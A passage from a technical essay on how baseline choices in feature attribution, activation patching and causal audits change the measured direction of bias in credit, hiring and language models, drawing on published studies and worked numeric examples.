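Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They suggest a baseline that shares the applicant's age and any other features the applicant cannot change. Those features then get zero attribution, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. This would be the wrong baseline for a bias audit, because it guarantees that sex gets zero attribution. An auditor would instead match the baseline to the applicant on everything except sex. The whole difference in output is then attributed to sex, and the two inputs form a counterfactual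 pair.

### Baselines on the decision boundary

Izzo and colleagues prefer a baseline whose output is at the user's decision threshold. With this baseline, the attributions sum to a positive number for every applicant above the threshold and a negative number for every applicant below it.

Many inputs usually produce an output at the threshold, so the method narrows the choice by treating the features evenly. For a simple model, it sets each feature that raises the output to the same percentile $p$ of its values in the data, and each feature that lowers it to the percentile $1-p$. With $p = 0.4$, the baseline applicant would have an income at the 40th percentile and debts at the 60th. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the output goes from its lowest value to its highest, so it must cross the threshold. For a network with several layers, the method repeats the search backwards from the output, which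 produces a set of baselines instead of one.

Tests of the method used 100 artificial datasets and 300 records of credit-card customers, some of whom had defaulted. One test replaced the most important features with their baseline values and measured how far the output was from 50%. Only the proposed baseline made this distance fall steadily to zero on all the data. The distance was expected to end at zero because the baseline was chosen to have an output of 50%.

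The other, more independent test was to remove the features that each method ranked highest, retrain the model, and check how much worse it became. A baseline made from a sample of real cases did best on the artificial data, and the boundary baseline did best on the credit data. Izzo and colleagues conclude that the two rank features about equally well.

Their search needs exponentially more computation as the number of layers grows, and they did not extend it to models that predict a quantity instead of a category. Their proof also assumes that every feature varies continuously, which is not true of sex coded as 0 or 1. A percentile of such a feature is normally one of the two codes, so the "neutral" applicant is still a man or a woman.

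*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching for points on the decision boundary and choosing one as the baseline for each input. It notes that researchers often discard the signs of attributions, which makes it impossible to tell whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The proposed method aims to make the sign interpretable, so that a positive value could show, for example, that a larger hippocampus moves a brain scan towards the "healthy" category. The paper tests the method only on artificial data. Giving each person a separate baseline also makes people harder to compare, because a difference between two attributions may come from the baselines.

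*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines neutrality by the output alone, as a prediction that gives every category the same probability. The method changes the actual picture step by step until the prediction is close to this reference, then adds up the gradients along the way. On six image-recognition networks, it clearly improved one measure of attribution quality and was competitive on others. With two categories, the equal-probability reference is 50% each, which may not match a lender's threshold, but the method also allows other references.

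Tests of attribution quality are unlikely to settle which baseline to use. Many delete the features with the largest attributions and measure how much the output changes. Deleting a feature means replacing its value, and the replacement is itself a baseline. A test that replaces features with zeros may therefore favour attributions computed with a baseline of zeros.

Tests with human users have not identified a best baseline either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they represent missing features. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, used a model's score to help them judge whether cases were risky, completing 3,735 case reviews. None of the eight versions made decisions more accurate than the score without an explanation, but the explanations made participants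 more confident. The usual numerical tests of quality also did not predict which explanations people found clear. An explanation with a poorly chosen baseline might therefore be just as convincing as one with a good baseline.

### Reporting the baseline

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They classify methods by five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
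- the baseline or sample of baselines
- the path from the baseline to the input
- how the method varies the input, if it tests nearby cases
- the rule for passing credit back through the layers of a network, if it uses one

They also propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. To specify the question, researchers should report the model and the exact output they are explaining, how they define and display the features, and the baseline. To specify the method, they should report how they represent absent features, the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties the method satisfies, and the size of any approximation error. As evidence, they should report a check that the attributions depend on what the model has learned, at least one measure of accuracy and one of stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

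In a bias audit, the first three items would reveal most of the sign changes described above. They cover the choice between probability and log-odds, the coding of sex, whether the signs have been removed, and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey object when researchers leave the baseline out or present one set of attributions as the only correct one, but they do not regard dependence on the baseline as a fault in itself.

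### How a background sample can hide bias

Naming the baseline does not always prevent manipulation, because a company could describe its sample as "500 women from our customer records" and still choose which 500. Laberge and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2023). They left the model unchanged and picked the sample so that a sensitive feature, such as sex, would explain less of the difference in outcomes between two groups. On real datasets, this reduced the size of the sensitive feature's attribution by up to 90%, and the statistical checks in their experiments did not detect the manipulation.

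Suppose a model starts everyone at 10 points, deducts 2 from women with an employment gap, and deducts 2 from anyone with little experience. An auditor wants to explain why an experienced man with no gap scores 10 while the women in the records all score 8. Half of these women are experienced but have a gap, and the other half have no gap but little experience.

| Women in the baseline sample | Average score | The man's attribution to sex |
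|---|---|---|
| 50% with a gap, 50% with little experience | 8 | +0.5 |
| 10% with a gap, 90% with little experience | 8 | +0.1 |

When the baseline is a woman with an employment gap, the man's 2-point advantage divides equally between sex and the gap, so sex gets +1. When the baseline is a woman with little experience, all 2 points go to experience and sex gets 0. By choosing mostly inexperienced women, the company cuts the attribution to sex by 80%. An auditor who checked only the scores would miss this, because every woman scores 8 in both samples. Comparing the women's employment histories with the full records would reveal the problem in this case, but a real dataset may have dozens of features to check. It is safer for the auditor to draw the sample.

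### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even when a baseline is chosen in good faith and well documented, an attribution cannot answer every question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that for flexible models such as neural networks, methods that satisfy completeness and linearity can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, such as predicting how the output would respond to a small change in a feature. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sums of its attributions for each model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy both conditions.

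Suppose two models use a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an applicant's value of 1, and both output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant. The first model's output might rise in a straight line, while the second's rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. A slight increase in the feature would then help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second, but completeness requires the attribution to be +1 for both.

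With a closer baseline of 0.9, the attribution is +0.1 for the first model and -0.2 for the second, which is the right direction for both. But a third model could change direction between 0.9 and 1, so no fixed distance guarantees the right direction for every model.

Attribution still has several uses despite the theorems. The +1 still correctly describes how the applicant's output differs from the baseline's. In a linear model, the weights show the effect of a small change directly. The theorems show only that a method can fail, so many practical models may also be simple enough for attributions to be informative.

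Sarpong and Commey interpret the result as proof that attribution methods must disagree with each other. The example above suggests a different reading, because integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both give +1 for both models. Although the two methods agree, neither helps predict the effect of a small change, so agreement between methods is not evidence that an attribution answers the user's question.

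Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model on inputs that test it. For a feature like sex, these inputs can be a counterfactual pair, two applications that differ only in sex. In the linear model that deducts 2 points from women, the woman's score minus the man's is -2 for every pair, whichever sex is coded 0. In the model that penalises only women with an employment gap, the difference is -1 for applications with a gap and 0 for the rest. The test covers only the model's direct use of sex, so it would miss a penalty applied through a related feature, such as part-time work.

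## Replacement values inside the network

A counterfactual pair can reveal that a model treats two applicants differently, but not which parts of the network cause the difference. To find those parts, researchers use ablation, which replaces the activity of one part with another value and measures how the output changes. If the part has the value $z$ on some input and the replacement value is $z_0$, then

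$$\text{contribution} = f(z) - f(z_0)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the output when the part has the value $z$ and the input stays the same. The replacement value is a baseline, and researchers commonly use zero, the part's average over many inputs, its value on a random input, or its value on the counterfactual input. When the replacement comes from another run of the model, they also call the method activation patching.

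Suppose a part writes 2 on inputs about "he" and 4 on inputs about "she", and each unit raises the model's score for the word "she" by one. If the two kinds of input are equally common, the part's contributions are:

| Replacement | Value | Contribution on a "he" input | Contribution on a "she" input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| Average | 3 | -1 | +1 |
| Random input | 2 or 4 | -1 on average | +1 on average |
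| Counterfactual input | 4 or 2 | -2 | +2 |

On a "he" input, the part pushes the model towards "she" if the baseline is zero and away from "she" if it is any of the others. The part always adds something to the score for "she", but it adds less on "he" inputs than on "she" inputs. The first result is the sum of these two effects:

$$(2-0) = (3-0) + (2-3)$$

The +3 is the average contribution over all inputs, and the -1 is specific to "he" inputs. An auditor studying how the model responds to gender needs the -1, while someone asking why the model ever writes "she" needs both.

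The average also depends on the mix of inputs. If 90% of them were about "he", the average would be 2.2, and the contributions would be -0.2 and +1.8.

### Replacement values that confuse the network

The example assumes that the output rises in a straight line with the part's activity, but it often doesn't. Suppose a part writes -1 on "he" inputs and +1 on "she" inputs, and the next step squares that value, giving 1 for both. The part's response to gender then has no effect on the output, and replacing its value with the counterfactual one correctly gives a contribution of 0. But the average value is 0, which no real input produces. Replacing the part's value with this average lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the part seems to matter on every input.

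Researchers documented this problem mainly on GPT-2. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". In one version of the experiment they added random noise to the embedding of the second "John", and in the other they replaced that name with "Mary". In both, they then restored one part of the network to its original activity and measured how far the right answer recovered.

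Earlier research had found that one attention head, a part that moves information between words, helps with this task by detecting the repeated name. The head appeared to be harmful when the corruption was noise, but not when the names were swapped. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise broke the head's normal behaviour. They found that the heads that copy the right name gave it 58% of their attention under normal conditions, but after the noise they gave it 26% and the other name 21%. Swapping the names left this mechanism intact and reversed the names' roles. The evidence is tentative, but it supports their advice to use a realistic counterfactual input where one exists.

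The results also depended on the scale. Zhang and Nanda missed one of two known harmful heads when they measured probabilities. After a swap, the original answer had an average probability of only 3%, so restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most 3 points. They found both heads when they used the difference between the two names' scores, a form of log-odds with no lower limit.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined tests of circuits, sets of parts that supposedly carry out a task together. In these tests, a researcher replaces the activity of everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. The original test of the GPT-2 circuit for the name task gave 87%. Changing the replacement value, or how much of the network to replace, could move the score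 above 100% or below 0%. A score below 0% means the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement value helps define the task. Replacing a part with zero also removes information that all the inputs share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with its average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what varies between them. In a hiring audit, an average over applications would keep what they share, such as the request for a yes-or-no answer.

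Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can harm a model's performance. It deletes information about the input, which is what the researcher wants to measure, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

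Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M(x;a)$ is its prediction with the part fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the distance between them. On the name task, for the median part of GPT-2, replacement with the optimal constant disturbed the predictions 11% as much as replacement with zero, 33% as much as replacement with the average, and 18% as much as replacement with a random input's value. So most of a typical part's apparent importance under zero replacement came from the choice of zero.

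Like other measures of distance, this one has no direction. The optimal constant also may not be neutral between groups. Suppose 90% of the inputs in the first example are about "he" and $L$ is the absolute change in the score for "she". The best constant is then the median value, which is 2. The part's contribution becomes 0 on "he" inputs and +2 on "she" inputs, the same as if the researcher had chosen men as the reference group.

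### Gender as a treatment

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used counterfactual values to trace gender bias through GPT-2. Mediation analysis, which comes from research on cause and effect, separates the routes by which a treatment works. For instance, a drug may affect a patient's health directly, but may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which also affects the patient's health. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the text, and the intermediate step, corresponding to the aspirin, is a part of the network.

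Their starting point is an unaltered sentence such as "The nurse said that". They measure bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})} = \frac{3.1\%}{22.4\%} \approx 0.14$$

A value of 1 would mean no preference. The intervention replaces "nurse" with "man", which raises the ratio to 31.5% / 2.4%, or about 13.1. For "doctor", where the stereotype is male, the replacement is "woman" and the ratio is the other way up. The total effect is the proportional change from the starting value:

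$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 93$$

Vig and colleagues then divide this effect into an indirect and a direct effect. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the word "nurse" but give one part of the network the activity it would have had with "man". To measure the direct effect, they change the word to "man" but hold that part at its "nurse" value. They find that much of the effect runs through relatively few parts.

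The baseline here is the model's response to "nurse", which already leans strongly towards "she". Because the formula divides by that response, a stronger stereotype makes the measured effect larger. If the ratio for "nurse" had been 0.5 and the ratio for "man" still 13.1, the total effect would have been about 25. Changing "man" to "nurse" would give -0.99 instead of +93. On a log scale, the two changes would be the same size, about +4.5 and -4.5.

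### A hiring test with company details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) combined a behavioural audit with an edit inside the network. They gave models real information-technology résumés, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In this simple setting, the instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

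The gaps grew when the prompts more closely resembled a real hiring process. Karvonen and Marks added the name of a company such as Meta or General Motors, details such as the job's location, and text about company culture from its public careers page. In some prompts, they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Averaged over the four instructions, interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

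Adding Meta's details to the prompt raised the racial gap from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for brief reasoning first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to be highly selective. That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

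A stricter cut-off can widen a gap in percentage points even if the model's preference stays the same. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one. If the preference stayed constant in log-odds, a 2-point gap at 87% would become a gap of about 4 points at 40%. The stricter cut-off therefore explains only a small part of the rise to 11 points.

The bias persisted at a similar size when Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either attribute.

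Removing names would not have fully solved the problem. On anonymised résumés, the models favoured candidates in an alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory. College names can also signal prestige or location, so this test alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

As in other direct comparisons between groups, these scores do not show which group's chances the models changed.

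### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the activity of four open-weight models while they ran. At each layer of a network, the activity is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. A difference between two groups then corresponds to a direction in that space. For race, the edit works as follows:

1. Run the model on artificial decision prompts from Tamkin and colleagues, and average the activity separately for White and Black people. Call the averages $\mathbf r_W$ and $\mathbf r_B$.
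2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $\mathbf u$.
3. Find how far each group's average lies along $\mathbf u$, and take the midpoint:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbf r_W\cdot\mathbf u + \mathbf r_B\cdot\mathbf u\big)$$

4. For every new input, move the activity $\mathbf v$ along $\mathbf u$ until it reaches the midpoint, leaving everything else unchanged:

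$$\mathbf v' = \mathbf v - (\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf u - b)\,\mathbf u$$

They did the same for gender and applied both edits at every layer and every token. In the "he" and "she" example, the edit would set the part to 3 on every input.

The simpler option is to set the position along $\mathbf u$ to zero. In preliminary tests this worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activity values made it more sensitive. Zero may also have been far from the values that either group normally produces, as it is in the example, where the part's output is never below 2.

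With the midpoint edit, the gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the bias from college names, although the direction it used came from prompts that stated race or signalled it through people's names. This supports the view that the models had inferred race from the colleges. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than half a point for Mistral Small and Gemma-2, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B, and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

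### Does the midpoint match an applicant with no stated group?

The small gaps after the edit are evidence that the direction carried much of the bias, but not that the midpoint is neutral. Giving everyone the same value along a direction removes the groups' difference there, whatever the value is. In the example, setting the part to 2, 3 or 4 on every input would close the gap equally well, but the choice would still affect how strongly the model favours "she" for everyone.

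In hiring, the equivalent is the overall acceptance rate. Karvonen and Marks report these rates for the realistic setting:

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | -6.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | -0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | +3.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | +13.5 |

Each résumé appears under the names of every group, so an edit that gave every group a result halfway between the favoured and disfavoured groups would barely change the overall acceptance rate. Gemma-2 fits this pattern, but Gemma-3 12B does not. Even if Gemma-3 12B's race and gender gaps had both been 12 points before the edit, its most favoured group, Black women, would have been only about 12 points above the average, assuming the two effects add. The edit raised the model's overall acceptance rate by more than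 that.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the realistic setting mainly to reduced bias. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points. But their explanation is hard to accept for Gemma-3 12B. Its MMLU score fell, which suggests that the edit also disturbed other abilities, and this could have made the model less selective.

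None of these rates describes applicants with no name. The midpoint would match the model's internal activity for them only if that activity lay halfway between the averages for the two groups, and it might not. If the model treats unnamed applicants as White, its activity for them should lie near the White average, and the edit would move it towards the Black average. Leaving out the name could also have its own effect, as it seemed to in Webster's résumé test.

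The midpoint also depends on which groups the researcher compares. Suppose the model's average activity along some direction is 2 for White applicants, 4 for Black applicants and 9 for Asian applicants. The midpoint between the first two is 3, but the average of all three is 5. A researcher could test whether either number is neutral by running the same résumés without names and measuring the model's activity along that direction.

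Matching acceptance rates alone would not settle the question, because a model can make the same decisions from different internal states. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found an example in a modified version of the same hiring task. They computed a direction for expertise by subtracting a model's average activity on statements by novices from its average activity on statements by experts. A candidate's expertise score was their position along this direction.

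These scores differed between demographic groups, but the models' hiring rates did not differ significantly. Pushing Gemma-2 9B towards the novice end of the direction still cut its hiring rate from 78% to 53%, although pushing it towards the expert end changed nothing. A higher internal score is not always an advantage, since rejected candidates in Llama-3-8B often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. The sign of an internal gap therefore does not establish the direction of bias in the model's decisions.

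### Zeroing the units that respond to a group

Zero can mean something different when researchers first rewrite the network's activity in other terms. Shan and Mueller used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe a model's activity as a constant plus a long list of features, most of them inactive on any given input. They argue that if the autoencoder is well trained, setting a feature to zero is equivalent to replacing the original activity with its average.

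This is more plausible for features that are rarely active. Suppose the autoencoder describes the part in the first example as 2 plus a feature that is 0 on "he" inputs and 2 on "she" inputs. Setting the feature to zero gives the part a value of 2 on every input. That is its value on "he" inputs, not the average of 3, so the researcher has made men the reference group just by switching off a feature.

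In Shan and Mueller's tests of Gemma-2 9B, the same replacement value, zero, reduced or increased bias depending on the attribute and on which features it replaced. Zeroing the features that contributed most to the model's predictions about names produced the 34% fall in racial bias mentioned earlier, but lowered the gender score by only 6.1%. For education, zeroing the most influential features raised the score by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for most professions. Zeroing features chosen for their correlation with education levels instead lowered the score by about 31%.

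Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, zeroed individual units in three small models. To choose the units, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in one attribute, such as "Christian" and "Muslim", and selected the units whose activity changed most. They then tested the models on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous, meaning the text does not settle the answer, and others are clear. A positive score means the model's answers lean towards the stereotype, and a negative score means they lean against it.

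For Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the units for one category hardly changed the overall scores:

| Units set to zero | Score on ambiguous questions | Score on clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70% | 1.75% |
| 40 units for religion | 1.63% | 1.94% |
| 20 units for age | 1.35% | 1.84% |
| 20 units for race | 1.59% | 2.01% |

The changes were larger on the questions about religion alone:

| Model | Religion units set to zero | Score on ambiguous questions | Score on clear questions |
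|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | -1.67% |

In the larger model, zeroing 20 units changed the bias score on clear questions from leaning towards religious stereotypes to leaning against them. In the smaller model, zeroing 5 units lowered the score on ambiguous questions, but zeroing 40 raised it. The tables have no margins of error, so the smaller changes could be noise.

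Scores changed even more on a Spanish version of the test. On clear questions about religion, the bilingual model Salamandra-2B started at about -6.9%. Zeroing 5 religion units moved the score to -11.6%, and zeroing 40 moved it to -0.5%. Zeroing units for other categories also changed the religion scores. For example, zeroing 5 age units moved the score on ambiguous religion questions from -9.7% to -14.8%.

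Martra and colleagues attribute the reversals to how they selected units. They ranked units by the absolute size of the response, so they selected both units that push towards a stereotype and units that push against it. Suppose a bias score of +1 comes from one unit that contributes +3 and another that contributes -2. Zeroing the first leaves a score of -2, zeroing the second leaves +3, and zeroing both leaves 0. Martra and colleagues propose using prompts whose biased response researchers already know, so that they can record the direction of each unit's effect and adjust the unit accordingly.

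The replacement value may also have contributed to the sign reversal. Zeroing the part in the "he" and "she" example would close the gap of 2 between the two kinds of input, but also lower the score for "she" by 3 on average. That drop could appear as a change in bias on a stereotype test. Repeating the experiment with each unit's average value instead of zero would largely remove the drop and show whether the signs still reverse.

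## Matching the baseline to the question

A model can favour a group relative to one baseline and penalise it relative to another, so an auditor needs a reason for choosing one. The rule in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, is to state the comparison that would answer the question and then take the baseline from it. *Reorganizing Graduate Statistical Inference for Modern Biostatistical Practice* (2026) proposes teaching statistics in that order. Students would first ask what quantity would answer the question if they knew everything about the population, then work out how to estimate it. A different outcome, population, scale or comparison gives a different quantity.

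Drug researchers already work this way. They call the quantity they want to estimate the estimand, and the FDA, the US drug regulator, says in its guidance that the estimand should reflect the clinical question. *Estimands in Real-World Evidence Studies* (2023) lists five attributes of an estimand, and each has a counterpart in an audit.

| Drug trial | Audit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The applications | Real applications for an employer's accounting jobs |
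| Treatments | The two conditions, one of which is the baseline | A Black name and a White name |
| Endpoint | The model's answer | Interview or no interview |
| Intercurrent events, such as a patient stopping the drug | Refusals and ties | A refusal counts as no interview |
| Summary | The scale | Difference in percentage points |

Counting or excluding refusals can greatly change a bias score, as it did when Llama-3.1-70B chose between men and women for transplants.

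Two comparisons can also sound alike but answer different questions. *Targeting Learning* (2020) distinguishes between comparing a fully treated population with an untreated one and comparing it with the current population. Suppose the employer in the running example wants to know what would happen if it hid applicants' names. The acceptance rate without names is 58%, 8 points higher than the rate for White names. But if 80% of applicants have White names and 10% each have Black and Asian names, the current rate is 50.9%, so hiding names would raise it by 7.1 points, which is the figure the employer needs for planning interviews.

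### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write such comparisons in terms of potential outcomes, the results that would occur under each condition. Let $Y_i(a)$ be the model's answer to application $i$ in condition $a$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The bias score for group $g$ is the average difference over $N$ applications:

$$b_g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[Y_i(g) - Y_i(0)\big] = r_g - r_0$$

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) explains that researchers can usually observe only one of the two outcomes. An employer who has read an application under one name cannot read it afresh under another. Researchers therefore compare averages across different cases. *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (2023) recommends first imagining the ideal randomised trial that would answer the question. An auditor can run that trial on a language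 model, because the model can process both versions of every application without the first affecting the second. Repeated runs can average out the remaining random variation.

The term $Y_i(0)$ has a meaning only if the baseline is a condition that could occur. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* describes a debate about this in obesity research, in which Hernán and Taubman argued that the outcome for someone "assigned" a body mass index of 20 is too vague to use in a comparison, because it depends on how the person reached that weight. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* makes the same point about "weight loss", which could come from exercise, depression or an amputation, and suggests specifying something like 30 minutes of vigorous exercise a day. According to *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, researchers need to specify the change precisely,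 even if no one can carry it out today.

To measure the effect of a change, the baseline must be a condition that an application can be in. An application with another name clearly meets this requirement. "No name" does too, once the auditor specifies whether the line is blank, missing or marked "Name Redacted". No application can have the average name of three groups, but an auditor can draw a name from them at random, which gives the same average result. No applicant can have a sex coded as 0.3. Equal shares and labour statistics are not conditions of an application either, so a score measured from them is a distance from a standard rather than the effect of a change.

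### Can race or sex change while all else stays the same?

People often say a name swap shows what would have happened to the same applicant if their race alone had been different. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) explains that the standard account of causation requires this comparison. Researchers disagree about whether the comparison makes sense.

The older, practical objection came from the statistician Paul Holland, who argued in 1986 that an attribute such as race cannot be a cause in an experiment, because changing it would turn the person into someone else. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* describes an opposing view that sex is a cause, whether or not anyone can change it, because height and hormones respond to it. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoided the difficulty by studying perceptions, since a researcher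 who cannot change an applicant's race can still change what an employer believes about it.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects that this still treats race as a trait like freckles. If race is a system of social meanings, a racial signal changes how people interpret the rest of an application, so two applications with the same wording may not present otherwise identical people. For example, if a researcher gives a Black and a White applicant the same high-school diploma, an employer may regard the diplomas as different evidence of ability because segregation left large differences in school quality. Naming a mostly White school or adding a test score would raise similar problems.

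A language model trained on human writing may make similar inferences, and an auditor can test this by varying the credentials as well as the name. For example, a degree might raise a model's acceptance rate from 40% to 50% for White names, but only from 42% to 48% for Black names. The acceptance rate for Black names would then be 2 percentage points higher than for White names without the degree and 2 points lower with it.

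In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a related objection to the causal diagrams that some researchers use to define fairness. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that one causal link can change without changing how the others work. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails when a feature is part of what makes a category what it is. A single Catholic can skip Sunday Mass, but if all Catholics replaced it with a Saturday service at a temple, being Catholic would mean something else and could have different effects.

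In a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, however, women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better. The overall gap arose because women were more likely to apply to departments with many applicants per place. The score for women is -9 points if the baseline is all male applicants and roughly 0 if it is men who applied to the same department.

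The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates the direct effect of sex on admission from its effect through the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of maths with men is part of what sex means in our society, so holding the department fixed does not isolate the effect of sex. The comparison within departments still answers the narrower question of whether departments accepted women at a lower rate than men.

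*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) applies the objection to fairness tests for algorithms and concludes that these tests might rely on an incoherent theory of what race is. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause.

### Changing a signal or one part of the bundle

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue in reply that researchers don't have to change race as a whole, because it is a bundle of elements, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which can change. One of their two designs exposes decision-makers to a racial cue, as a name swap does. The other compares people within one group who differ in a single element, such as skin tone.

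The element has to be closely tied to race. According to a table in Wasow and Sen's lecture *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2025), about 90% of Americans with the surname Washington are Black, compared with 75% of those with the surname Jefferson. An audit using "Jefferson" might therefore find a smaller effect simply because the name is a weaker signal of race.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that the bundle metaphor assumes the category keeps its effects when one stick changes. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, criticizes it on different grounds, arguing that a name signals race but is not part of it. A name swap gives the applicant the name they would plausibly have had as a member of the other group. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but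 a researcher can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer.

This works only if the reader recognises the signal. In a 2004 audit of employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan left out names such as Maurice and Jerome because people in a survey did not perceive them as African-American, even though birth records showed that they disproportionately were.

A researcher can also compare cases where a signal is present with cases where it is absent. Weinberger cites a study by Grogger and Ridgeway that compared police traffic stops during the day with stops at night, when officers supposedly cannot see a driver's race before stopping the car. The night-time stops are the baseline, much like applications with no name.

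Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's later paper cites evidence that Black names also trigger beliefs about social class and criminal records. A researcher who thinks these beliefs are part of perceiving race should let them vary with the name, while one who thinks they are separate should add details that rule them out. This choice can reverse the measured direction of bias. For example, a Black name might lower a model's acceptance rate by 4 points relative to a White name, but raise it by 1 point when both applications mention the same wealthy neighbourhood. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that statistics alone cannot determine which figure measures discrimination, and that researchers also have to explain what race is and what equal treatment requires.

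Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos (2024), in *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry*, show that audits of human readers may fail to separate race from the readers' other beliefs, because people see the racial cue and the additional details at different times. An employer could delete an email after seeing the sender's name, before reading the details. This is less of a problem with a language model, which processes the whole prompt before it answers.

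The two sides largely agree that the result of an audit that changes only a name matters, but they disagree about why. Weinberger considers the audit a fair test because the name tracks race. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that it can be evidence of discrimination, but only because most people agree that applicants with these credentials deserve the same treatment. On either view, calling the baseline "the same person, but White" is misleading. It is more accurate to call it "the same application with a name that people associate with White applicants" and list the other details that the auditor kept the same.

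### Which baseline answers which question

The table matches six common questions to baselines.

| Question | Baseline | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would another name have changed the decision? | The same application with a name from the other group | Only the name differs | The name may also suggest class or age, or the model may react to any change in wording |
| Does mentioning a group cost anything? | The same application with neutral text of similar length | It shows whether saying nothing would have been better | The model may assume a group anyway |
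| Does a tool meet a legal ratio? | The selection rate of the most selected group | The rule specifies it | In small samples, chance affects which group comes top |
| Do the outputs misstate the world? | Statistics for the same place, period and definitions | The question is about accuracy | Matching the statistics can reproduce existing inequality |
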